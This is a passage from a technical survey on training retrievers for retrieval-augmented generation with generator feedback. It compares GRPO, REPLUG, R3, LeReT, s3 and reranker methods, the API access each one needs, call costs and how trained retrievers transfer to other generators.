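Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no critic. It samples several lists for the same question and uses the group's own average as the baseline. With $G$ samples, the advantage of sample $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose eight draws from the three passages produce the misleading one four times, the supporting one three times and the harmless one once. The mean reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.93, so the advantages are −0.94, +1.21 and +0.13, respectively. GRPO uses these advantages in PPO's clipped objective.

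Zhang and colleagues chose GRPO for HARR to avoid training a critic, which would have to predict the final reward from a long search history with no feedback until the last step. However, GRPO needs several complete searches for every question. They set the clipping limit to 0.2 and left out the penalty that many systems add to keep the policy near its starting point.

Dividing by the standard deviation is questionable. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the software library that HARR uses, warns that it may bias training according to how difficult each question is, and describes a setting to turn it off. With a 0/1 reward, a right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one among eight, but only 1 if four of the eight are right. The problem is worse with F1. If four lists score 0.40 and four score 0.42, perhaps because of one extra word, the advantages are −1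 and +1, the same as if four answers were completely wrong and four completely right.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also cancel the effect of a heavier penalty for false answers. In a group of four false answers and four abstentions, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether a false answer loses 1 point or 9, because the division removes the scale. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, false answers and abstentions. Someone who sets a heavy penalty to protect users would do better to subtract the group mean without dividing, or to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Hugging Face also supports.

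HARR's objective also averages over the searches in each sequence, which may be unhelpful. Each choice in a sequence of four searches counts half as much as each choice in a sequence of two. Hugging Face describes a similar flaw in training language models, where long poor answers receive too little penalty per token. HARR may likewise penalize each choice in a long failed search sequence too little.

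### Why DQN is a poor fit

Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the other algorithm that Bacciu and colleagues named for RRAML, usually have one output per action. That would work for choosing one passage from 30, but there are about 17 million ordered lists of five passages from the same pool. Training would try only a tiny share of these lists, and the algorithm would have to find the one with the highest estimated value, both during training and in use.

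One way to shrink the problem is to pick one passage at a time and treat each pick as an action. Each step then has at most 30 options, but the network has to predict how a half-finished list will turn out. A Plackett-Luce policy needs only the 30 scores that the retriever already calculates. DQN's one advantage here is that it can keep learning from old generator answers long after the policy has changed, while policy-gradient methods usually discard them after one or a few updates. This might justify using DQN when the generator is expensive to run and the pools are very small.

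### What the generator has to reveal

The training methods need three levels of access:

| Access | What the trainer receives | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Written answers | REINFORCE, PPO or GRPO for the retriever, with rewards such as exact match, F1 or a judge's score |
| Token probabilities | The probability of a given answer or label | REPLUG, FFRR and the log-probability reward of Yuan and colleagues |
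| Weights | Everything inside the model | Joint training, and the attention-based reward of Jia and colleagues |

Joint training needs the language model's weights only because it updates them. Lewis and colleagues maximised a sum that equals the average reward of a policy that picks one passage, where the reward is the probability the language model gives to the right answer. To train the retriever alone, the training software needs only one such probability per passage and can calculate the gradient exactly, as in the worked example.

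With text-only access, a trainer can approximate that probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the right answers, but this takes many calls. If the true probability is 0.3, the estimate needs about 21 answers to have a standard error of 0.1. Policy-gradient training avoids these repeated calls because it can use one noisy result from each list, and the noise averages out over many updates.

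Some APIs return the probability of each token the model wrote, and perhaps of a few alternatives at each position, as OpenAI's API reference page *Create a model response* describes. FFRR could work with these probabilities if each label began with a different token and the correct label's first token was among the alternatives. They aren't enough for REPLUG, which needs the probability of a reference answer that the model may never write.

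Even log-probabilities are becoming unavailable from commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers calls to Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probabilities field as ignored in requests and always empty in responses.

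Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini and then withdrew them from newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced them on the company's Vertex AI service and wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests which had worked now returned an error. A developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug. The reply on Google's forum was that the change was intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities.

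So a retriever trained for one of these models usually has to learn from text, as RRAML proposed.

APIs can also make text-only rewards noisier. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, according to Anthropic's page, and OpenAI tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on. Users of those models can't reduce the randomness in the answers, so the same passages may earn +1 on one call and −1 on the next. The gradient is still right on average, but training needs more samples.

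### Counting the generator calls

HARR's settings give a rough idea of how many calls a run takes. Training lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 16 and groups of eight search sequences. The paper doesn't specify whether the batch size counts samples or questions. In Hugging Face's library it counts samples, so 16 would mean two questions with eight sequences each, or 1,600 sequences in the whole run. If Zhang and colleagues meant 16 questions per step, the total is 12,800.

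Each search takes one call to write the sub-query and one to summarise the results, and the final answer takes another. If a typical sequence has two searches, that is five calls:

| Meaning of "batch size 16" | Search sequences | Generator calls |
|---|---|---|
| 16 samples (2 questions) | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 16 questions | 12,800 | 64,000 |

These totals exclude HARR's filtering for questions with varied rewards, which took eight search sequences per question. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many questions passed. If half did, and the run used each question once, finding 200 suitable questions would take 3,200 sequences, or 16,000 calls, twice as many as the training itself. Filtering a training set of tens of thousands of questions would take far more.

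HARR ran open models on its own GPUs, so these calls took a few hours of computing. A team using a commercial API would pay for each call, and might have to pay again when the provider replaced the model. A simpler system with one search and one answer per question would need only one call per sample, or 1,600 calls for a run with the smaller batch, and twice as many with a judge model.

### A PPO run that didn't learn

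In a 2025 course project, three Stanford students tried to train a retriever with PPO, but it failed. They used questions and passages from MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries. They first trained the retriever to imitate choices labelled as correct, then switched to rewards based on a frozen generator's answers.

Because GPU memory was limited, the retriever chose from a small "in-batch" corpus, usually about 128 passages, instead of the full collection of 8.8 million. This corpus held the passages that belonged to the questions in the same batch. The reward was the similarity between the embeddings of the generated and reference answers. It was cut by 70% for non-answers, by half for answers of fewer than two words, and by 30% for answers that mostly repeated the question.

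Over 300 steps, the reward fluctuated without a lasting rise. Its smoothed average levelled off at about 0.41, and the last value was 0.44. The critic's loss fell from above 5 to about 2.8 but repeatedly rose again along the way. The retriever's loss stayed near zero.

The students suggest several causes, none of which they tested:

- Gradients may not have passed properly through the retriever's encoder.
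- The similarity reward may have been too weak, leaving the policy in a poor local optimum.
- The critic may have been too small, or its training signal too noisy.
- The small corpus may have made rewards almost the same whatever the retriever chose.
- Errors in MS MARCO's labels may have corrupted the signal.

The small corpus convincingly explains another of their failures. In the imitation stage they also tried PPO with a ranking score as the reward, and that score was almost always close to its maximum because the correct passage was nearly always among the top three. The small corpus explains the later run less directly, since the reward there was 0.41 out of a maximum of 1. But that reward could still have depended little on which passages the retriever chose. If the correct passage reaches the generator every time, replacing the other passages may hardly change the answer. The similarity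 score may also be nearly as high for a wrong answer of the right kind as for a correct one.

Something more basic seems to have gone wrong, judging by the critic's numbers. The reward is always between −1 and 1, so a critic that always predicted 0.41 would have a squared error below 2. If the reported loss is an ordinary squared error, the trained critic did worse than that constant. One possible reason, though this is also a guess, is that the students used GAE, which combines rewards over successive steps, although each question involved only a single choice. If their program treated separate questions as steps in one sequence, the critic would have been trained to predict rewards for other questions as well.

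The retriever's near-zero loss is less informative than the students think. At the start of each round, PPO's objective equals the average advantage, which is about zero if the software centres the advantages, even when the gradient is large. The flat reward is much better evidence. The students also contradict themselves by stating in one place that the retriever's encoder was frozen during PPO and in another that gradients had to flow through it. If the encoder was frozen, that is enough to explain the flat reward.

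So the project is poor evidence that reinforcement learning can't train a retriever. HARR avoided several of these problems by drawing its candidates from the whole of Wikipedia, filtering out questions with constant rewards and using no critic. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered.

### When the rewards contain a signal

A policy gradient can only compare outcomes that occur, so training has little to reinforce if the retriever almost never draws a useful list. For example, if 1% of draws lead to a right answer, a group of eight draws contains at least one right answer only 7.7% of the time, and the other groups provide no learning signal under a 0/1 reward. Training therefore needs to start from a retriever that already finds some good passages. HARR started from embedding models that other developers had trained for search.

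The students' warm start shows how this stage can fail. Their supervised training pushed each question's similarity to the correct passage towards 1 and to all the others towards 0. With one correct passage among 128, a retriever that gives every passage a similarity of 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.008. Training moved towards that solution, which removes the differences needed to rank passages. Adding a softmax and another term to the objective roughly doubled the average size of the similarities, but the retriever still ranked passages worse than before training.

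Very easy questions are as useless as very hard ones. If each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $G$ rewards in a group agree is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight, the chance that all samples get the same reward is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, but 43% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. Hugging Face's library records the share of samples in such groups during training, which is worth watching because it can grow. HARR filtered its questions using the untrained retriever, so a question that gave mixed results at that point may give only right answers later in training.

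The retriever also has to vary its choices. At HARR's temperature of 0.05, the car passage in the mile example has a probability of 0.94, so 61% of groups of eight would contain only that passage. A higher temperature would sample the running passage more often, but it would also use generator calls on lists that the finished retriever would never return, because it takes its top passages without sampling.

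The variation in reward also has to come from the passages. If the generator answers a question correctly half the time whichever passages it receives, the question easily passes HARR's filter, but the retriever learns nothing from it. Before training, a team could take 200 questions, draw eight lists of passages for each and call the generator twice on every list, which takes 3,200 calls in a system with one search per question. If rewards differ as much between two answers from the same list as between answers from different lists, the retriever has little to learn from those questions.

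## Training on passages sorted by their effect on the answer

In policy-gradient training, the retriever learns about a passage only when it samples that passage. An alternative is to run the generator on each candidate passage, sort the candidates by their effect on the answer, and train the retriever on them as ordinary labelled data. The retriever can then learn from a useful passage that it would rarely have picked, but the generator has to process every candidate.

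### REPLUG

*REPLUG* sorts passages by degree, without calling any of them good or bad. The retriever fetches 20 passages for a query $q$ and turns their similarity scores into probabilities $P$. A frozen language model reads the query with each passage in turn and calculates the probability of the correct text $y^*$. A second softmax turns those results into target shares $Q$:

$$P(d\mid q)=\frac{\exp\big(s(q,d)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(s(q,d')/\gamma\big)},\qquad Q(d\mid q,y^*)=\frac{\exp\big(p(y^*\mid q,d)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(p(y^*\mid q,d')/\beta\big)}$$

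Training brings $P$ closer to $Q$ by reducing the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_d P(d\mid q)\,\ln\frac{P(d\mid q)}{Q(d\mid q,y^*)}$$

Both temperatures, $\gamma$ and $\beta$, are 0.1. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.6 with one passage, 0.5 with another and 0.1 with a third. The target shares are then 0.73, 0.27 and 0.005.

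This looks like supervised training, but the objective is very close to the policy-gradient one. Writing out the logarithm and multiplying by $\beta$ gives

$$\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=-\sum_d P(d\mid q)\,p(y^*\mid q,d)\;-\;\beta H(P)\;+\;\text{constant}$$

The first sum is the average reward of a policy that picks one passage, where the reward is the probability of the correct answer. The second term, $H(P)$, is the entropy of the retriever's probabilities, and it favours spreading them over several passages. REPLUG maximises the total of the two, and it needs no sampling because the language model has already scored all 20 candidates.

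Training REPLUG through an API works only if the API returns the probability of a text that the user supplies, once for every passage. OpenAI's GPT-3 Curie provided these probabilities for REPLUG's training. A run of 25,000 steps, with 64 queries per step and 20 passages per query, uses 32 million of them. Today's commercial APIs don't return them, so training REPLUG now requires a model with open weights.

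The formula also fails on long continuations, though not on short answers. REPLUG trained on ordinary text, with 128 tokens as the query and the next 128 as the correct continuation. Even if every token had a probability of 0.5, the whole continuation would have a probability of about $10^{-39}$, and the softmax would give all 20 passages equal shares. The method must use some average per token, as the paper's mention of perplexity suggests.

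Training the retriever helped more with predicting text than with answering questions. When eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models predicted ordinary text, REPLUG reduced their prediction error by 4.7% on average with an untrained retriever and by 7.7% with the trained one. In question answering, most of the gain came from adding the untrained retriever. OpenAI's Codex model correctly answered 40.6% of Natural Questions without retrieval, 44.7% with the untrained retriever and 45.5% with the trained one. On TriviaQA the figures were 73.6%, 76.8% and 77.3%. The trained retriever also barely improved on the untrained one when Zhang and colleagues compared REPLUG with HARR.

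### How R3 labels passages

R3 uses yes-or-no labels instead of shares. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforced Contrastive Learning*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Before training, the retriever fetches 100 passages for each training question, and the generator answers from each one separately. A passage is positive if the answer contains a reference answer and negative if it doesn't. R3 drops questions whose passages are all positive or all negative.
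2. The software also records the probability of the reference answer with each passage. It keeps the highest value among the negatives, $T^+$, and the lowest value among the positives, $T^-$.
3. For the first half of training, the retriever learns from these stored passages.
4. In the second half, the retriever searches again with its current weights and fetches 20 passages. R3 works down the list. A passage is positive if the reference answer's probability is above $T^+$ and negative if it is below $T^-$. R3 discards anything in between.
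5. R3 stops at the first negative, which becomes the "hard negative". It picks a positive at random from those it has already passed. If either is missing, a stored passage takes its place.

Suppose the highest probability among a question's stored negatives is 0.30 and the lowest among its stored positives is 0.15. R3 labels a new passage with a probability of 0.45 as positive and one with 0.05 as negative, and it discards one with 0.20. The thresholds save time because calculating a probability takes a single pass through the generator, while writing an answer takes one pass per token.

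In the mile example, the car passage ranks first and is negative, so R3 stops there and never reaches the running passage. But if the running passage was among the original 100, R3 can still use it as the positive, whereas HARR would have to draw it from a pool of 30.

Like REPLUG, R3 needs the probability of the reference answer, so in this form it can't run on an API that returns only text. Zhou and Chen checked that this probability is a good stand-in for whether the model's written answer is correct. On 1,000 training questions from Natural Questions, Llama3-8B answered 49.1% correctly when given the retriever's top passage, and 85.1% when given whichever of the 100 passages made the reference answer most likely.

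A passage can still be labeled positive without contributing to the correct answer. When asked who sang "Buddy, Can You Spare a Dime?", Llama3-8B answered "Bing Crosby", presumably from memory, because the retrieved passage names the songwriters but no singer. The passage was still labeled positive. Dropping questions that the generator answers correctly with all 100 passages removes only the clearest cases.

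For true-or-false and multiple-choice tasks, R3 skips the thresholds and checks whether the correct label is the most likely next token. A passage can count as positive by a tiny margin. For example, one health claim is that a vaccine for breast and ovarian cancer has potential, and the retrieved passage describes vaccine trials for prostate cancer and melanoma. Llama3-8B gave the correct label, "true", a probability of 0.116 and "false" 0.109, so the passage counted as positive.

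### The contrastive step

R3 then trains the retriever to score each question's positive passage above the other passages in the batch $B$:

$$L=-\sum_i\log\frac{\exp s(q_i,d_i^+)}{\sum_{d\in B}\exp s(q_i,d)}$$

Conversely, a second term compares each positive passage with all the questions. A batch of 128 questions has 256 passages, so each question is compared with its own positive, its own hard negative and 254 passages that belong to other questions.

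The three passages from the worked policy-gradient step show how this differs from using rewards. If they were the whole batch, one step of size 1 would change their scores as follows:

| Passage | Starting probability | Policy gradient | Contrastive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.457 | −0.419 | −0.457 |
| Supporting | 0.374 | +0.405 | +0.626 |
| Harmless | 0.168 | +0.014 | −0.168 |

The contrastive step lowers the misleading passage's score more than the harmless one's, but only because the misleading passage started with a higher score. R3 also gives both passages the same negative label, because it labels a passage negative whether the model answers falsely or abstains.

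Choosing the hard negative by rank partly compensates for this, because near misses tend to rank high. Choosing a random negative instead lowered accuracy from 39.8% to 38.7% on Natural Questions and from 69.5% to 68.7% on PubHealth. A designer who cares most about false answers could also skip negatives that only made the generator abstain. That would require written answers during training, or a fixed abstention phrase whose probability the software could check.

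### Searching with the current weights

Step 4 would normally require rebuilding the index after every update. R3 avoids this with SiDR, an earlier retriever by the same researchers, whose embeddings have one number for each of its vocabulary's 30,522 tokens. The index records only which tokens appear in each passage. To score a passage, SiDR adds up the question's weights for the tokens that the passage contains. Training might, for instance, raise the weight of "athlete" for the mile question without making the index out of date.

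R3 then uses the current encoder to embed and reorder the 20 passages it found. Training therefore changes the passages' embeddings as well as the question's. This gives R3 an advantage over HARR, which freezes its document encoder. If two passages have nearly identical embeddings, training HARR can't move their embeddings further apart.

Zhou and Chen also tried rebuilding an ordinary index three times during training, which worked much worse. But SiDR's large embeddings didn't fit on their GPUs, so they used a different retriever for that test, and the index may not explain the whole difference.

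### Is this reinforcement learning?

Zhou and Chen call R3 reinforcement learning in another version of the paper's title, on the grounds that the retriever tries passages and learns from the results. Several months earlier, in *OpenRAG* (Zhou and Chen, 2025), they had called nearly the same procedure contrastive learning. The HARR paper counts R3 among methods with "contrastive or reinforcement-inspired objectives".

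The training resembles reinforcement learning in that the data depend on the current retriever and the labels come from outcomes. But the retriever always takes its top 20 passages instead of sampling by probability, and the loss doesn't estimate the gradient of the average reward.

There is a mathematical link all the same. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* describes training on successful attempts alone as a form of supervised training weighted by reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves that, with rewards of 0 or 1, such training raises a lower bound on the average reward. The argument carries over to a retriever. Suppose passages come from a distribution $\mu$, and the policy $\pi$ gives them different probabilities. Since $u\ge 1+\ln u$ for any positive $u$,

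$$J=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi(d)}{\mu(d)}\,r(d)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mu}\Big[r(d)\Big(1+\ln\frac{\pi(d)}{\mu(d)}\Big)\Big]$$

On the right-hand side, training can change only the average of $r(d)\ln\pi(d)$, so raising the log-probability of successful passages raises the bound. The two sides are equal when $\pi$ matches $\mu$, and the gap between them grows as the retriever changes, which is a reason to search again during training, as R3 does.

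R3 fits this argument only loosely, because its softmax covers whatever passages are in the batch. The argument also fails for negative rewards, which reverse the inequality, so it does not cover a reward of −1 for a misleading passage. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) presents removing negative examples as a simple way to keep training stable, but for a retriever those examples contain the evidence of damage.

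### What R3 gained

Zhou and Chen trained a separate retriever for each of five tests, with Llama3-8B as the frozen generator. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the generator reads one passage. E5 is a strong general-purpose retriever:

| Test | Original retriever | E5 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 42.2 | 43.2 | 47.8 |
| TriviaQA | 62.0 | 63.2 | 65.8 |
| HotpotQA | 39.1 | 35.7 | 47.1 |
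| PubHealth | 63.5 | 64.7 | 69.5 |
| ARC | 56.9 | 58.0 | 59.2 |

The paper reports an average gain of 5.2 points over the original retriever. R3's results against Self-RAG, which retrains the language model itself, are mixed.

These gains are several times larger than HARR's, but the experiments differ too much to show which method is better. R3 started from a retriever with about 0.2 billion parameters and trained it for 80 passes through the data. HARR trained stronger retrievers for only 100 steps.

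The gain on Natural Questions also depends heavily on the starting point. The retriever in the table had already learned from two sets of labelled passages, MS MARCO and then Natural Questions. R3 gained only 1.4 points, from 42.7% to 44.1%, when it started from a version trained only on Natural Questions. It gained 5.4 points when it started from a version trained only on MS MARCO, but the resulting 39.8% was still below the 42.7% from ordinary training on Natural Questions' own labels. On TriviaQA, R3 did better than ordinary training, with 65.8% against 63.6%. Feedback from the generator is thus most valuable where good passage labels don't exist, as with PubHealth's health claims.

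Zhou and Chen found that training on both the stored passages and the new searches improved the retriever more on Natural Questions and PubHealth than training on either alone. Replacing the contrastive loss with REPLUG's KL divergence brought early gains that soon levelled off at a lower accuracy. They suggest that a small encoder can't reproduce the generator's detailed preferences. The contrastive loss only requires the encoder to rank a positive passage above the negatives, while the KL loss also requires it to match how much better each passage is than the next.

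R3 doesn't always find more passages that contain the answer. On TriviaQA, the share of top passages containing the answer fell from 56.1% to 53.9%, while the generator's accuracy rose by 3.8 points. R3 must therefore have learned something about how Llama3-8B uses passages, and that may not help another model.

### When the generator changes

Zhou and Chen gave the trained retrievers to three other generators without further training. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the original retriever and one passage:

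| Test | Llama3-8B (used in training) | Llama3-Instruct | Phi-3-mini | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | +5.6 | +3.6 | +2.5 | +2.2 |
| TriviaQA | +3.8 | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 |
| HotpotQA | +8.0 | +1.7 | +1.6 | −0.6 |
| PubHealth | +6.0 | −2.0 | −2.9 | −3.4 |
| ARC | +2.3 | −0.5 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

On the three question-answering tests, the other generators gained 1.6 points on average, compared with 5.8 for Llama3-8B. The paper gives two baselines for Llama3-Instruct on Natural Questions, 45.2% and 47.2%, and its gain there is only 1.6 points if the higher one is used. On PubHealth, all three generators did worse than with the original retriever. The largest drop was with ten passages, where Llama3-Instruct fell from 71.8% to 66.1%. Llama3-Instruct is Llama3-8B with further training, so accuracy can fall even for a generator closely related to the original one.

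The losses on PubHealth developed late in training:

| Generator | Original retriever | After the first half | A quarter into the second half | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 63.5 | 65.7 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Llama3-Instruct | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 50.1 | 49.8 | 50.4 | 46.7 |

A quarter of the way through the second half, Llama3-8B had gained 4.2 points and the other two were about where they started. Over the rest of the training, Llama3-8B gained another 1.8 points, while the others lost 1.9 and 3.7. Checking a second generator during training would show when to stop.

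In *OpenRAG*, Zhou and Chen suggest that tasks with a one-token answer make it easy to overfit to one model's next-token predictions. The prostate-cancer passage supports this. It shifts Llama3-8B towards "true" by only 0.007, which is little reason to treat it as evidence, and it could easily shift another model the other way.

Fact-checking doesn't seem to prevent a retriever trained on one model's feedback from helping other models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Relevance to Utility*, trained an evidence retriever with feedback from one fact-checking model. Five other fact-checking models labelled claims 0.5 to 2.4 points more accurately with the evidence it retrieved than with their original evidence. But the retriever also learned from sentences people had marked as evidence, which probably kept it from overfitting to that one model.

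The losses on PubHealth don't necessarily contradict the finding of Amiraz and colleagues that largely the same passages distract different models. Their comparison used passages that don't contain the answer, and it covered question answering, where R3's gains mostly did transfer. The same passages may distract different models even if different passages help them answer correctly.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues studied the second question with four models in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025). They counted a passage as useful to a model if the model answered correctly with it and wrongly without it. Each model did best with its own useful passages, usually second best with passages chosen by people, and worst with passages useful to another model. On Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 80.3% with its own useful passages and 70.5% with those chosen by people.

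Part of that gap follows from the definition. If a model can answer a question from memory, no passage counts as useful to it, so its list is empty and can't help a model that needs a passage to answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 36% of Natural Questions from memory, and Qwen3-8B answered 25%. The study is therefore stronger evidence that models differ in what they have memorized than that they use the same passage differently.

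This matters to a team using a commercial API whenever the provider replaces its model. A retriever trained for question answering will probably keep some of its advantage, while one trained for fact-checking may do worse than the original retriever. The team should keep the original and test both on the new model.

Retraining may be expensive. If the API returns only text, R3's first step alone requires 100 answers per question, or a million calls for 10,000 questions. The team could instead train with an open-weights model as a stand-in, much as REPLUG used Curie's scores to train a retriever for Codex. But then, from the first day of use, the retriever would serve an API model it wasn't trained with, so the team should expect the smaller gains, or the losses, shown in the transfer table.

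## Training a component around a fixed retriever

A team that trains its retriever for one generator may have to retrain it for the next, and a team that searches through a commercial service can't retrain the retriever. Several systems therefore leave the retriever and the generator unchanged and train a separate component. This can be a model that writes the search queries, a model that picks among the results, an agent that does both, or a few sentences in the generator's prompt.

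The component's position determines which damaging passages it can stop. A query writer acts before the search, so it can bring in evidence that the user's own wording would miss, but it can't remove a bad passage that comes back with that evidence. A selector acts after the search. It can drop the passage about Joséphine's horse, but if the search didn't return one about Napoléon's, the selector can't add it.

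### Writing better queries

Hsu, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding by Trying*, give the example of someone driving from the Bay Area to Lake Tahoe on a Friday night who wants a good dinner and no traffic. No single document answers this, so a system might look up the towns along the way, then the traffic forecast, then restaurants in one of the towns. Their query writer, LeReT (Learning to Retrieve by Trying), takes the question and the documents found so far and outputs the next query.

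Training has four steps:

1. Three or four prompts, each with different worked examples, lead the language model to write different queries for the same question.
2. The retriever runs each query, and the software scores the documents found so far.
3. Any two queries with different scores form a training pair. One set of documents, usually a high-scoring one, becomes the starting point for the next search.
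4. The model learns to write such queries without the worked examples, and then learns from the pairs to prefer the better query.

The score is average precision, which compares the results with a list of articles known to support the answer:

$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k=1}^{N}P(k)\,\mathrm{rel}(k)$$

Here $R$ is the number of supporting articles, $P(k)$ is the fraction of the first $k$ documents that are supporting, and $\mathrm{rel}(k)$ is 1 if document $k$ is supporting and 0 otherwise. If a question's two supporting articles are ranked 1 and 4, the score is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

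The last step minimises a squared error for each pair, with $w$ as the better query, $l$ as the worse one and $\pi_0$ as the model before this step:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(w)}{\pi_0(w)}-\log\frac{\pi(l)}{\pi_0(l)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

Training widens the gap between the two queries' log-probabilities until it has grown by $1/(2\tau)$, which is 10 at LeReT's setting. This target doesn't depend on how much the queries' scores differ, so it is the same for a pair scoring 0.75 and 0.70 as for a pair scoring 1 and 0.

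The table gives recall after the last search, and how often Llama 3.1 70B then gave exactly the right answer. HotpotQA allows two searches and HoVer, a fact-checking test, allows four:

| Query writer | Test | Recall, untrained | Recall, LeReT | Right answers, untrained | Right answers, LeReT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HotpotQA | 54.7 | 77.1 | 41.0 | 52.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HotpotQA | 70.9 | 79.9 | 51.0 | 54.3 |
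| Llama 3 8B | HoVer | 50.0 | 76.9 | 61.5 | 69.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | HoVer | 50.1 | 79.4 | 61.7 | 71.5 |

These gains are large, although adding worked examples to the prompt raised Llama's recall on HotpotQA to 64.8% without any training. The method also worked with Azure AI Search, a commercial service, where retraining the query writer raised recall on HotpotQA from 18.5% to 60.0%.

Stronger generators benefited more from the better documents. In a separate test on HotpotQA, the score of the small model Gemma 2B rose by 5.1 points and GPT-4's by 17.3. GPT-4 still scored lower than Llama 3.1 70B, at 50.7% against 53.5%. Hsu, Khattab and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often replied that the answer wasn't in the documents, while weaker models guessed. Exact match counts such a reply as an error, so it may undervalue a generator that guesses less.

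LeReT's reward does little to discourage retrieving damaging passages. A query that finds both supporting articles first and a misleading passage third gets a perfect score, and a misleading passage at rank 1 lowers the score no more than an irrelevant one would. The reward also requires a list of supporting articles for every training question, which most document collections don't have.

Rewarding the answer would avoid the need for that list, but it worked much worse here. With the F1 of the generator's answer as the reward, recall on HotpotQA after two searches rose only from 55.5% to 56.8%, partly because a generator can answer correctly from memory after a poor search. In 25% of the training pairs, scoring by answers ranked the two queries in the opposite order from average precision, and in another 38% it put one query ahead where average precision had them tied. Hsu, Khattab and colleagues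 count all these pairs as wrong. That is too harsh, since two sets of documents with equal scores can differ in how much they help the generator, and capturing that difference is the reason for using its answers. Their comparison measures recall and average precision, which use the same labels as the winning reward, so we can't tell from it which version led to better answers.

### Search agents

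In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) got better results from an answer-based reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write queries and choose among the results. The model starts with an ordinary search for the user's question. In each round it picks up to three documents, then either stops or writes another query. The frozen generator reads every document the model picked.

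The reward, "Gain Beyond RAG", compares the generator's accuracy with the agent's documents and with those from the ordinary search:

$$\mathrm{GBR}(q)=\mathrm{Acc}\big(G(q,D_{\text{s3}})\big)-\mathrm{Acc}\big(G(q,D_{\text{RAG}})\big)$$

An answer is accurate if it contains a reference answer or if a judge model accepts it. The formula gives −1 when the agent spoils an answer that an ordinary search would have got right. This never happens in training, because Jiang and colleagues removed every question that the generator could already answer after an ordinary search. The second term is therefore always 0, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Abstentions and false answers both earn 0, so the reward gives the agent no incentive to abstain rather than answer falsely.

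Training took 20 steps, 2,400 examples and just under two hours on five A100 GPUs. These figures exclude the filtering, which cut about 170,000 questions to 70,000 and required the generator to answer most of them. A team with less computing power could reduce this work by filtering only as many questions as it planned to use.

The table gives average accuracy on six question-answering tests. IRCoT is an untrained agent of the same size, and the Search-R1 column uses the documents found by the 7-billion-parameter version of that model:

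| Frozen generator | Ordinary search | IRCoT | Search-R1's documents | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.5 | 51.6 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (used in training) | 50.6 | 53.1 | 56.4 | 57.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 51.1 | 54.0 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Searching several times without training accounts for up to three points of the gain, and s3 scores another four to five points higher. The two generators not used in training benefited from s3 as much as the one that was. But the agent can pass the generator up to nine documents, so some of its lead may come from the additional text.

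Results on medical questions are indirect evidence that s3 avoids some damage. Claude 3 Haiku answered 76.9% of BioASQ's yes-or-no questions correctly without documents, 73.3% with passages from an ordinary search of Wikipedia, and 77.3% with passages from s3. Across five medical tests, its average was 65.3% without documents, 65.1% with ordinary retrieval from Wikipedia, and 68.3% with s3. These are net figures, so they don't show how many right answers each method turned wrong.

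The agent's choice of documents has a modest effect on accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues gave the generator every retrieved document instead, accuracy fell on four of the six general tests and rose slightly on the other two. The agent's selection had a larger effect on the length of the text passed to the generator, which it cut by a factor of 2.6 to 4.2.

### Choosing among the results

A selector chooses among the retrieved passages without changing the search. The bridge model of Ke and colleagues (2024) is a selector placed between a frozen retriever and a frozen generator. It takes the question and the retrieved passages, and outputs the passages to pass on, in order. It first learns to imitate lists of passages that worked well, and then trains by reinforcement learning on the quality of the final answer. It can drop a misleading passage, but a reward based only on correct answers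 adds no extra penalty for keeping a misleading passage rather than a useless one.

DynamicRAG also chooses how many passages to pass on, up to 15. Its reranker first imitates an existing reranker. It then samples several lists for each question and learns to prefer the list with the highest reward to the one with the lowest. Sun and colleagues trained the generator as well, so most of their results don't isolate the reranker. One test used an unchanged GPT-4o, with these exact-match scores:

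| Test | No passages | Top 20 passages | Reranker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.0 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
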